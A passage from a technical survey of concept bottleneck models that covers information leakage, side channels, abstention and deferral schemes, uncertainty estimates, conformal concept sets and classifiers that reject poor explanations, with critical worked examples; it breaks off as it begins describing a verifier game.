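Researchers usually define leakage through mutual information. I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces our uncertainty about B. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives two definitions, where Cᵢ is the true label of a concept, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it and Y is the class label:

- leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)
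- leakage of the label: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

In the digit experiment, the true concepts never vary, so they carry no information about whether a digit is odd. Answering a balanced yes-or-no question correctly 69% of the time requires at least 0.11 bits of information, so the two scores together must have leaked at least that much.

These comparisons can miss leakage when the concept scores are also inaccurate. A poor fur detector loses information about fur, which may cancel out what it gains about snow. Makonnen and colleagues avoid this by asking what the scores add once we know the true concepts:

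I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C),

where H is the remaining uncertainty. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's scores together, and compare their losses. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly moved in the right direction, but some were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. Boosted decision trees gave the most reliable estimates and random forests the least. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose separate scores for leakage of the label and between concepts, and report that both strongly predict how a model behaves.

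None of these measures would detect a correct concept score that is based on the wrong features. If an encoder predicts "black wings" from the shape of a crow, its scores can still equal the labels, and the measured leakage would be zero. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023) found that when two concepts are highly correlated, a model may learn only one and use it to predict the other. Changing the image can reveal this. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) altered features that should be irrelevant to a concept and found that many of the concept-based models in use changed their concept predictions. Independent training and hard scores don't prevent this failure, so even a CBM with no leakage can give an unfaithful account of what it detected in the image.

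### Retraining on shuffled concepts

Park uses a negative control to detect leakage. He shuffles the concept labels across the training images, so that a picture of a train may get the concepts of an apple, and retrains the model. The concepts still occur as often as before and in the same combinations, but they are now unrelated to the images. If a model's predictions depend on the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy should fall to chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100.

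Park's own model links related concepts so that correcting one updates the others. It scored 1.0%, as did a CBM with hard scores. A stochastic CBM, which also models the links between concepts, scored 5.0%. The label-free CBM scored 65.3%, slightly above the 64.8% it had reached with the correct concepts.

A label-free CBM uses no human concept labels. Its concept layer sits on top of a frozen network and is trained to match CLIP's ratings of how well each concept fits each image. A linear head is then fitted to the continuous concept scores. The CIFAR-100 model has 892 concepts. Even if each score is an arbitrary mixture of the frozen network's activations, that many scores can preserve most of the information in the activations, and the head can then recover the class. This would also explain Yan and colleagues' finding about random words.

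The result shows that models trained this way can be accurate without meaningful concepts. It doesn't prove that a model trained on the correct concepts ignores their meaning, because shuffling produces a different model. Park therefore also tested the original models by replacing their concept scores with the true values, which should help a model that uses the concepts as intended. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, correcting 50 of the 143 concepts raised the hard CBM's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3% but lowered the label-free CBM's from 86.7% to 77.8%.

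Leakage is a likely cause of this drop, but there may be others. Park corrects a continuous score by replacing it with the average score of training images that have the same concept label. This also removes legitimate differences of degree, such as how furry an animal is. In addition, the "true" values are CLIP's labels, some of which are probably wrong.

### Concepts labelled by other models

Many recent CBMs get their concept labels from vision-language models like CLIP, because labels from experts are expensive. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared such models with an ordinary CBM trained on human labels, using the same vocabulary for all of them. The tasks were to find a red pill in computer-generated scenes, predict the gender of celebrities from 39 other attributes, and identify bird species.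 VLG-CBM, one of the models tested, gets its labels from an object detector that responds to text.

| Task | Model | Label score (F1) | Concept score | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Scenes | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Scenes | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Celebrities | Human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Celebrities | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
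| Celebrities | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | Human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Birds | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

The concept score is described as the area under the ROC curve. Guessing normally scores 0.5 on that measure, so the figures below 0.5 may be on a different scale, but the differences are large. On the scenes and the birds, the label-free CBM predicts the label almost as well as the model with human concept labels, though its concept scores are far worse.

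The leakage score compares two simple classifiers that predict the label, one from the true values of the concepts and the other from the model's scores for them. Debole and colleagues start with the concepts least related to the label and add the others one at a time. They average the second classifier's advantage over these steps, counting it as zero whenever the second classifier does no better than the first. The label-free CBM gets only 0.01 on birds because the true bird attributes are assigned by species, so they already identify the species very well and the model's scores can hardly do better. A model can therefore have a leakage score near zero even if its concept scores don't measure the concepts they are named after.

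Better labels would solve part of the problem. The detector behind VLG-CBM labelled the bird attributes with 97% precision and 90% recall, and VLG-CBM had by far the best concept score on birds among the models without human labels. On the artificial scenes, the best labeller, CLIP, reached only about 30% precision and 30% recall. CLIP dates from 2021, and current models would probably do much better. But even with human labels, the ordinary CBM leaked on the celebrity photographs, mostly through a few concepts such as "big lips" and "bald".

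Adding more concepts may worsen the problem. The published versions of these models use up to ten thousand concepts and are more accurate on birds than the versions compared here. Debole and colleagues suspect that a larger vocabulary retains more information about the label even when its concepts are meaningless.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the field is wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, so the image contains information about the label that the concepts lack. A model without leakage cannot use this information, and he cites user studies in which people cared more about accuracy than interpretability. He also objects that critics call leaky models uninterpretable without giving a testable definition.

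He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation consists of a part C̄ᵢ, which a user changes when correcting the concept, and a remainder Rᵢ. Sufficiency requires that the remainders R together supply what the concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

Localization requires that C̄ᵢ tells the head as much about the label as the true concept would, once everything else is known:

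I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −i means all the other concepts.

To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss, which is the label loss when every concept is set to its true value. Since the head already has the correct concepts, the remainders can lower this loss only by carrying information that the concepts lack. He proves that, if corrections stay localized and the head is flexible enough, minimising this term is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. There is no such proof for localization, but he suggests that it follows from neural networks' tendency to learn the simpler of two solutions.

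His main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. The leaky model has 500 extra neurons, with no concept labels, that feed the head directly. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM, and its concepts were about as accurate. It also became more accurate as he corrected its concepts. Without the extra loss term, several leaky models hardly responded to corrections when the vocabulary was incomplete. To check that the leaky model uses the concepts in the same way as the independent one, he compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 for two independent models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra term, the overlap was 2.01.

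These experiments refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they don't settle whether the explanations are faithful. Suppose the wolf classifier, whose score is 3 × snow + 0.5 × thick fur, has only "thick fur" in its vocabulary, and an extra neuron carries the snow. Correcting the fur from absent to present raises the score by 0.5, as it should, so the leakage is benign. An explanation that lists "thick fur: +0.5" is accurate about fur, but it omits the 3 points that decided the label. If the snow had leaked into the fur score instead, the explanation would have attributed the whole effect to fur. Benign leakage avoids this false attribution, but the explanation still needs to report what came through the extra neurons.

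In the bird experiment, the extra neurons must have contributed a lot to the leaky model's predictions. If the independent model is about as accurate as 22 attributes allow, removing the information in those neurons would change at least a quarter of the leaky model's predictions. The overlap in weights doesn't rule this out. For example, if five concepts each have a weight of 2 and the 500 neurons each have a weight of 0.1, the five largest weights all belong to concepts. But if every concept and neuron has a value of 1, the concepts contribute 10 in total and the neurons contribute 50.

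Another of his experiments shows even more clearly that a model can respond to corrections without having faithful explanations. He trained an ordinary network with the extra loss term but no concept loss, treating 22 of its neurons as concept scores. The network learned to respond to corrections, and its neurons came to track the concepts to some extent, with an average area under the ROC curve of 81%, compared with 94% for the independent CBM. But a network that has learned to use correct values supplied by a user can still rely on something else when it predicts without them.

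Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that users can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but says that this applies to any model with an incomplete vocabulary. However, 22 attributes can fully explain why a model without leakage called a bird a crow, because the head received nothing else, even though they can't fully explain why the bird is a crow. The surrogate error provides a definition of faithfulness that anyone could test, because it measures how closely a reader can reproduce the model's output from the concepts in the explanation.

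### Measuring a side channel

The extra neurons are a side channel, a path by which information reaches the head without passing through the concepts. Because this path is separate from the concepts, a designer can switch it off and see what changes. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, run each model in two modes. In the default mode the side channel works normally, and in the bottleneck mode its content no longer depends on the input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which both modes give the same label. They report that existing models trained only for accuracy rely heavily on the side channel. Penalising the difference between the modes during training reduces this reliance and makes the models respond better to corrections.

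The score can be high even when the side channel decides every prediction. One example is the wolf classifier with snow in the side channel, applied to the collection where fur and snow match in 90% of the photographs. With snow fixed at its average of 0.5, the classifier's output is 1.5 + 0.5 × thick fur, which exceeds the threshold of 1.5 only if the fur is thick. The two modes then agree on 90% of the photographs, although snow decides every prediction in the default mode. The score is also less precise than the paper reports. For 60% agreement on 1,000 test inputs, the paper gives a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality it cites yields about 56% to 64%.

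A model may still need a side channel when its concept vocabulary is complete. Debot and Marra give the example of a label that is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear head can't compute this label from the concepts alone, but it can if the side channel supplies the product c₁c₂, because the label equals c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂. Designers may therefore have to choose between a simple head that needs a side channel and a more complex head that uses only named concepts but is harder to follow.

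*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how much a model relies on its concepts rather than its side channel using Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every possible order of adding the inputs. When the concepts' share is near zero, correcting them has no effect. Randomly switching off parts of the side channel during training raises their share. The paper's model kept nearly the same accuracy after the researchers removed up to 55% of the concepts. Accuracy is therefore almost no help in detecting missing concepts, so a developer has to monitor the side channel.

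### Exact contributions from concepts without names

*FaCT* uses the network's own features as concepts and makes their contributions exact, rather than starting with named concepts whose scores may not match them. It inserts an SAE into an image network and passes only the SAE's reconstructed activations to the later layers. Anything the SAE fails to reconstruct never reaches the output, so the concepts leave no part of the output unexplained. In the reported tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, accuracy fell by less than three percentage points.

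The split is exact because of the network's special layers, called B-cos layers. They have no constant terms, and each computes

output = (w·x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1),

where w has length 1 and cos(w, x) measures how well the input x lines up with w. For a given image, the cosine is just a number, so the layer acts as a weighted sum of its inputs. A chain of such layers is also a weighted sum, so the score of a class is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. The same method splits each concept's activation into contributions from individual pixels.

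These contributions correctly divide up the output the network computed, but they don't always predict what happens when a concept changes, because the weights depend on the input. Suppose a single layer has B = 2, w = (1, 0) and two concepts with values 3 and 4. The cosine is 3/5, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The first concept contributes all of it and the second contributes nothing. Yet if we remove the second concept, the cosine becomes 1 and the output rises to 3.

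The concepts also come without names. In one example, the network labels a basketball photograph "volleyball", and the explanation shows several concepts that contribute to both labels. A separate tool matches features to common English words, and the best of its three suggestions for each concept included "balls", "jerseys" and "flexible", although the "flexible" concept seems to respond to arms and legs. In a user study, 38 volunteers rated the concepts as much more interpretable than the network's ordinary channels. Showing which pixels activated a concept helped most in the early layers. But a volunteer can find a consistent pattern in the pictures and still give it the wrong name, so the names need the same checks as those of any other SAE feature.

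## Can a model withhold its concepts and still predict?

An ordinary CBM can't withhold its concepts and still predict, because its head predicts only from them. Lockhart and colleagues built the Sidecar CBM, which can do so because it has a second way to predict the label.

### A second route to the label

In a Sidecar CBM, one network outputs a probability for each concept and also its own prediction of the label. A separate head, trained on true concept labels, can predict the label from the concepts. A switch chooses between the two labels:

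- If the highest concept probability is above 0.75, the model shows the concepts and gives the label that the head predicts from them.
- Else, it returns NULL in place of the concepts and gives the network's own label.

The head receives concepts rounded to 0 or 1, which limits leakage.

In one test, the model had to predict whether each CIFAR-10 picture showed something living. The concepts were the ten original classes, such as "cat" and "truck", so every picture had exactly one concept. Lockhart and colleagues randomly deleted some concept labels from the training data to imitate incomplete annotation.

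| Concept labels missing | Accuracy of a standard CBM | Accuracy of the Sidecar CBM | Inputs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 96.4% | 65.3% |
| 25% | 87.6% | 95.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.3% | 95.6% | 11.0% |
| 75% | 50.4% | 95.5% | 0.5% |

With 75% of the labels missing, the Sidecar CBM is 95.5% accurate and the standard CBM is 50.4% accurate, but the Sidecar explains only about 50 of the 10,000 test images. With half the labels missing, it explains about 1,100. The 95.5% is unsurprising because the Sidecar works as an ordinary network on nearly every image, and an ordinary network trained only to separate living from non-living things scored 95.4%. The standard CBM's 50.4% is also a weak baseline, since six of the ten classes are living and answering "living" every time would score 60%.

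The loss of coverage may come more from the training labels than from unclear pictures. If training counted each missing label as 0.5, the average label for a concept that is present would be 0.75 with half the labels missing, exactly the switch's threshold, and 0.625 with 75% missing. This would fit the results of a similar test on handwritten digits, where coverage was 88% with a quarter of the labels missing, 42% with half and 0.1% with 75%. If this is the cause, lowering the threshold or training only on the labels that exist could restore much of the coverage.

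### What the switch misses

Checking only the highest probability makes sense when each picture has exactly one concept. On the bird photographs with 112 attributes, one score of 0.99 would release the whole list, even if the other 111 scores were 0.5. The rule can also withhold a good explanation. If "snow" is the only concept, a husky on a lawn gets a score near zero and the user gets NULL, although the absence of snow explains the label. Measuring how far each score is from 0.5 would avoid both problems.

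The experiments removed concept labels but never a whole concept, so the network always saw some labelled cats. If "cat" were missing from the vocabulary, a picture of a cat might get low scores for every concept, and the model would rightly abstain. Or the picture might score 0.8 for "dog", and the model would explain a correct prediction with the wrong animal. Deleting one concept from the vocabulary and counting how many pictures of it still receive explanations would show which outcome is more common.

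Unfamiliar inputs raise the same concern. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested image networks on pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, and on microscope images. The networks had no class for either and spread the pictures over many unrelated labels. A Sidecar CBM would catch such a picture only if all its concept scores were low, so a single confident mistake would let it pass the switch.

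When the model abstains, which probably happens on the harder images, the user gets a label from a network that gives no explanation. The published accuracy combines images with and without explanations. With no labels missing, for example, the overall 96.4% could mean 99% on the explained images and 91.5% on the rest. With separate figures, users would know whether to treat NULL as a warning about the label.

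### Withholding the label until somebody has checked

Joren and colleagues take the stricter approach and withhold the label as well. Their conceptual safeguard also has a head trained on true concept labels, but it doesn't round uncertain concepts. It runs the head on every combination of present and absent concepts and weights each result by the probability of that combination:

P(label) = Σ f(c) · Πₖ P(cₖ | x),

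where f(c) is the head's probability for the combination c. Suppose the only unsettled concept in a picture of a skin lesion is "irregular blood vessels", with a probability of 0.6. The head gives melanoma a probability of 95% if they are present and 5% if they are absent. Rounding 0.6 up to 1 would give 95%, but the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%. The system abstains if the result lies between τ and 1 − τ. If its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the cases it rates at 90% are melanomas, its answers will be right at least 1 − τ of the time.

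A person can then confirm selected concepts. To decide which ones to ask about, the method computes

gain = q(1 − q) · (f₁ − f₀)²,

where q is the probability of the concept, and f₁ and f₀ are the label probabilities if the person finds it present or absent. For the blood vessels, the gain is 0.24 × 0.9² = 0.19. A concept with q = 0.5 that shifts the label probability by only 0.1 has a gain of 0.0025, so the expert's time is better spent on the vessels.

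Joren and colleagues tested the method on two skin diagnosis tasks with 17 concepts, two bird identification tasks with 112, and two artificial tasks with deliberately noisy concepts. The table gives coverage at τ = 0.1. For the last two columns, a person confirmed concepts within a 20% budget. These concepts were chosen at random for the ordinary CBM and by gain for the safeguard.

| Task | Network without concepts | Ordinary CBM | Safeguard | Ordinary CBM, random confirmation | Safeguard, selected confirmation |
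|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0% | 0% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 72.9% |
| Skin cancer | 0% | 0% | 36.6% | 15.9% | 39.0% |
| Warblers | 100% | 74.0% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Flycatchers | 82.7% | 44.2% | 36.5% | 46.2% | 100% |
| Artificial, less noise | 32.3% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 33.9% | 44.7% |
| Artificial, more noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.2% |

The gain for melanoma is large, but there were probably only 70 test images, since all the melanoma percentages are multiples of 1/70. In that case, 14.3% would be ten images. Oddly, raising the budget from 20% to 50% lowered the coverage for warblers from 100% to 92.7%. On both bird tasks, the network without concepts covered more images than the safeguard did until a person helped.

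The formula assumes that the image affects the label only through the listed concepts. If a relevant concept is missing from the vocabulary, the safeguard may still abstain because the listed concepts leave the label uncertain. In the collection where thick fur goes with snow 90% of the time, a safeguard that uses only fur can give "wolf" a probability of at most 90%. At τ = 0.05 it would never answer, even after a person confirmed the fur. Uncertainty that remains after a person has confirmed every listed concept is therefore a sign of a missing concept or an inherently uncertain label. At τ = 0.15 the same safeguard could answer every time, and it would be wrong whenever only one of thick fur and snow is present.

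### Asking a person about single concepts

Joren and colleagues assume that people confirm concepts correctly. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*. In their model, each concept and the label have an extra output for deferring to a person. The penalty is 1 if the model answers wrongly. If it defers, the penalty is λ, plus 1 if the person is wrong. The model should therefore defer when the person's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than λ. If the model has a 70% chance of being right and the person has a 95% chance, the model should defer at λ = 0.1 but not at λ = 0.3.

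One experiment used CIFAR-10 with 16 concepts that do not distinguish a deer from a cat. When the model could defer both concepts and the label to people without penalty, accuracy was 98.4%, and it deferred the label for about 18% of the images. Accuracy fell to 90.7% if it could defer only concepts, and to 91.9% if it could defer only the label. Real people supplied the label answers, but the concept answers were simulated and always correct. Deferring concepts did not help on the bird photographs, where the simulated people made mistakes about concepts.

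For one photograph of a sparrow, the model deferred five of the 112 concepts to a person, including some about the bird's underparts, which grass partly covered. Without the person's answers, it would have predicted the wrong species. With this kind of abstention, the user learns which parts of the explanation the model couldn't supply, whereas a Sidecar CBM would show either all 112 scores or none.

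### Measuring doubt about a concept

All of these systems depend on a good estimate of the model's uncertainty. A probability of 0.5 for "good service" in a restaurant review could mean that the review is ambiguous, that it doesn't mention the service, or that the training data contained no phrase like the one in the review. Newer CBMs are designed to distinguish these cases.

Eunji Kim and colleagues' probabilistic CBM (2023) represents each concept as a distribution instead of a point and uses the distribution's spread as the measure of uncertainty. According to *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), this uncertainty rises when the relevant part of an image is hidden, and higher uncertainty goes with lower accuracy. However, *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found sample images in which the same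 model's uncertainty was low for concepts that were hard to see. Those images were only illustrations.

Evidential models predict something like two counts, a for the concept and b against it. The probability is a/(a + b), and the usual measure of uncertainty is 2/(a + b). Counts of 50 and 50 give the same probability as 1 and 1, but an uncertainty of 0.02 instead of 1. *ReCBM* (2026) uses this kind of uncertainty to repair doubtful concepts with evidence from related ones. The repair may improve the label, but it could also add "thick fur" because the picture shows snow. To avoid inventing concepts this way, the explanation could mark the repaired ones or leave them out.

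Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, measure two kinds of doubt separately. Five concept predictors read the same text, and their disagreement indicates what the model hasn't learned. Another output learns from human annotators how unclear the text is. On the restaurant reviews from CEBaB, they split the predictions into four groups and proposed a response to each:

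| Predictors disagree | Text is unclear | Proposed response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Automate | 78.8% |
| Yes | No | Collect training data | 56.6% |
| No | Yes | Send to a person | 85.7% |
| Yes | Yes | Abstain | 65.3% |

If the aim is to avoid errors, this is the wrong group to abstain on. The model is wrong on 35% of it, compared with 43% of the group marked for more training data. Collecting data may improve a later model, but it doesn't protect current users from the current model's errors. The model is most accurate on the group sent to a person.

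The model's measure of unclear text is more useful for explanations than for predicting errors. Annotators answered "unknown" for 52% of the concept labels and about 75% of those on noise, often presumably because the review didn't mention it. The measure's correlation with these answers was up to 0.785, compared with 0.356 for the best earlier method. The model learned this from the annotators' answers, since removing the measure also lowered the correlation to 0.356. A model trained this way could report that a review doesn't mention noise, which an ordinary concept score can't express.

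Inputs unlike the training data remain difficult. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) presents a model whose concept representations stay in their normal range even for these inputs, so human corrections still work. However, this may remove a warning sign, because a monitor that looks for unusual representations would have less to detect.

### Sets of concepts with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the truth. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction*, apply it to the concepts of a CBM. They score how badly the network's predictions fit the true concepts in labelled images it hasn't trained on. With 99 images and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. The set for a new image contains every answer that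 would score no worse than the cut-off. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score for its true concepts is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the set contains the truth at least 90% of the time.

The guarantee holds even for a useless network, but the network's prediction sets will be very large. A network with scrambled weights would have to list most of the possible answers, which would show that it predicts poorly. The guarantee does not cover a picture of random static, because the picture comes from a different source.

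Sets can also preserve explanations that a Sidecar CBM would withhold. If a picture gets 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", the switch returns NULL, even though "a cat or a dog" is a good reason to answer "living".

In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) build one set of candidate concepts and another of candidate labels, then use known rules to remove candidates from either set that are inconsistent with the other. For example, if the task is to add two digits, and the concept set contains the pairs (3, 5) and (8, 5) while the label set contains 8 and 9, only (3, 5) and 8 remain. On chest x-rays, this reduced the average concept set from 5.3 combinations to 2.9, but the sets contained the truth 83% of the time instead of 91%.

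Another of their results shows how such a set can become an explanation made up to fit the label. They trained a model to add digits without telling it what the digits were, and it learned wrong digits that often gave the right sum. The conformal sets then contained all 100 possible pairs, which correctly showed that the model couldn't identify the digits. Applying the rule of addition cut them to 12 pairs on average, which still contained the right one 90% of the time. But since the first set excluded nothing, the 12 pairs are just those that add up to a plausible label. The explanation comes from the label, though a reader would assume that the label came from the explanation. A method could avoid this by abstaining whenever the concept set contains nearly every possible combination before the rules are applied.

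A conformal set can also be empty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) give each class a template of the concepts it should have. They add up the differences between an image's concept scores and each template, and keep the classes whose total is below the cut-off. If no class qualifies, the set is empty and the model rejects the image. With a target of 95%, it rejected 53.3% of bird photographs, 5.4% of everyday pictures and no skin images.

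These rejections are poor evidence that the inputs were unfamiliar. On the everyday pictures, the nearest template gave the right label 99% of the time, so a method that aims to include the right label 95% of the time has to leave it out for some easy images. About 80% of the rejected everyday pictures and 60% of the rejected birds would have received the right label. The bird result also breaks the guarantee, since an empty set can't contain the right label. Zhang and colleagues note that accuracy on birds was much lower in testing than in training, so the calibration images may have been easier for the network than the test images.

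A guarantee can also leave out something a reader would expect it to cover, such as whether the accepted concepts are in the image. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) uses a related method to filter concept labels before training. A language model proposes the concepts and an object detector looks for them. The guarantee limits three losses, which measure whether the accepted concepts are relevant, varied and representative of the class. All three losses fall as the method accepts more concepts, so limiting them can't limit how many accepted concepts are absent from the image.

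### Which of the four cases lead to abstention?

Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods on all four cases in which no concept applies. The table shows which cases each method should detect, given how it works.

| Method | No listed concept is in the input | The model doesn't use a concept that is present | The vocabulary lacks the feature that matters | The input or network is meaningless |
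|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidecar CBM | Yes, if all scores are low | No | Only if all scores are low | Only if all scores are low |
| Conceptual safeguard | No, it treats absence as evidence | Not as designed | Partly, if the label stays uncertain | Only if the label becomes uncertain |
| Probabilistic and evidential CBMs | No, if the model is sure of the absence | No | No | Only if uncertainty rises |
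| Mukherjee and colleagues' model | Yes, if annotators marked such cases | No | No | Only if the predictors disagree |
| Conformal concept sets | No | No | No | A scrambled network, but not a strange input |
| Zhang and colleagues' templates | Only if every template is far away | No | Only if every template is far away | Only if every template is far away |
| Deferring CBM | No | No | Partly, by passing the label to a person | No |

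The column for unused concepts is almost empty because these methods measure a model's confidence that a concept is present, and a model can have high confidence that the ears are present without using them in its prediction. The safeguard could find concepts that its head doesn't use from a term already in its gain formula, f₁ − f₀, which is the change in the label probability when the concept changes from absent to present. The system could leave out any concept for which this difference is close to zero.

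That would not detect a score that measures the wrong thing. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats this as a further kind of uncertainty and examines whether a concept's score stays stable when the head changes. If the score for "thick fur" depends on which head the encoder trained with, the model should withhold that concept even when the score is 0.99.

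## Can a separate check reject a bad explanation?

A network can be confident in a prediction that comes with a bad explanation. The wolf classifier may be almost certain about a wolf in snow while the explanation lists only ears and muzzle, so a threshold on confidence would not catch the error. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model's confidence predicts the quality of its explanations, using the area under the ROC curve, where guessing would give 0.5. The area was 0.62 when the task was to predict whether breast cancer patients need surgery and 0.58 when it was to predict people's income. When the task was to tell sleep from wakefulness in recordings of brain activity, the area was 0.24, so the more confident predictions tended to have the worse explanations.

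### Learning to recognise a bad explanation

Stradiotti and colleagues therefore train a second classifier, called REX, to judge the explanations. If REX scores an explanation below a threshold τ, the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation and passes the case to a person. One way to set τ is to base it on how many cases people have time to handle.

The explanations are feature attributions, which give each input feature, such as age or education, a number for its contribution to the prediction. REX receives these numbers and two measurements:

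- Faithfulness is high if the prediction changes when somebody alters the features that the explanation marks as relevant, and stays the same when they alter the others.
- Stability is the average correlation between ten explanations of the same prediction. These can differ because KernelSHAP, the explanation method, relies on random sampling.

REX learns from explanations already labeled good or bad. The researchers simulated these labels for five datasets. They labeled an explanation bad if it was among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable, or if it was implausible according to a fixed rule. When the task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, for instance, a plausible explanation had to give both sex and race a contribution of exactly zero.

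| Task | Share of bad explanations | REX | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer surgery | 33% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Sleep or wakefulness | 60% | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Gender of celebrities | 33% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Income | 27% | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Reoffending | 43% | 0.99 | 0.75 |

REX ranks first on every task, but the labels give it an advantage. They depend on faithfulness, stability and a plausibility rule that checks the contributions, and REX receives the faithfulness, stability and contributions as inputs. The label is therefore a fixed function of REX's inputs, and the 0.99 on reoffending mostly shows that a classifier can learn a simple rule from examples. On the sleep task, REX hardly does better than a rule that prefers the least confident predictions, which would score 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. Choosing that rule would require labelled examples, but so does training REX.

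The plausibility rule also treats some faithful explanations as bad. If a model relies on race to predict reoffending, a faithful explanation must assign race a contribution, and the simulation then labels it implausible. Passing such a case to a person makes sense, but the model is at fault, not the explanation. Auditors need to see these explanations, so a system like REX should record any it withholds.

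To collect real judgments, Stradiotti and colleagues asked 175 football fans to rate explanations of a model that estimates how likely a shot is to result in a goal. The fans saw the players' positions, the predicted probability, and arrows showing how much each of five features, such as the distance to the goal, raised or lowered it. Five people rated each of 1,050 explanations, and 718 explanations remained after the researchers removed careless raters and explanations on which the raters strongly disagreed. REX scored 0.64 on these, compared with 0.46 for confidence and 0.53 for the best competing method, which also learns from human ratings. This result is weaker than any of the simulated ones, even though leaving out the disputed explanations probably made the task easier.

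The fans rated how consistent each explanation was with the one they would have given. These ratings measure plausibility, so a rejector trained on them could show "pointed ears" for the wolf classifier and withhold "snow". REX's only protection against this is the measured faithfulness, which has little influence if the labels don't depend on it.

Stradiotti and colleagues tested REX only on feature attributions for tabular data. A list of concept importances from a fixed vocabulary has the same form, so REX could also take it as input and use the surrogate error to measure faithfulness. But the list would omit any concept missing from the vocabulary, so REX would have to detect the gap from the surrogate error alone.

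### Replacing a poor explanation with a costlier one

A system that detects a poor explanation can also try again with a better method. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) does this for Shapley values. Computing these exactly takes one run of the model for every combination of features, or 2ᵈ runs for d features. That is 4,096 runs for a dataset with 12 features and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for one with 58. A much faster method trains a second model to estimate all the values at once, but some of its estimates are poor.

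Two methods have been proposed for finding the poor guesses. One is to train the guessing model 20 times from different random starting points and measure how much the resulting models disagree about an input. The other is to train a further model to predict the size of the error. Both could pick out inputs with better explanations. For the half of the inputs that looked most reliable, the average squared error was below 0.003 on income data, compared with 0.014 for all inputs. It was below 0.007 instead of 0.032 on toxic text, and below 0.07 instead of 0.11 on restaurant reviews. The gain was smallest for predicting the popularity of news articles, at 0.025 instead of 0.032.

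The other inputs get a mixture,

λ × quick guess + (1 − λ) × slower estimate,

where the slower estimate comes from running the model on a random sample of combinations. It has errors of its own, which is why mixing helps. Suppose the quick guess has an average squared error of 0.10, the slower estimate has 0.05, and the two errors are independent. The best λ is then 1/3, and the mixture's error is 0.10/9 + 4 × 0.05/9 = 0.033, lower than either. In the experiments, the mixture reduced the error even where the slower estimates were worse than the guesses, whereas simply replacing the guesses increased it.

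This method never abstains, since every input gets an explanation of one kind or the other. Because it aims only to match the exact Shapley values, it can correct errors in the guesses but not faults in the Shapley values themselves, such as how they split credit between two factors that matter only in combination.

A similar design might work for concepts, using quick importance scores for most predictions and the slow search through sets of erased concepts only where the quick method looks unreliable. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested only Shapley values, on text and tables.

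### A classifier that has to convince a verifier

Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, build the check into the classifier. A frozen network first turns an image into concept scores. Three other networks then play a game with these scores:

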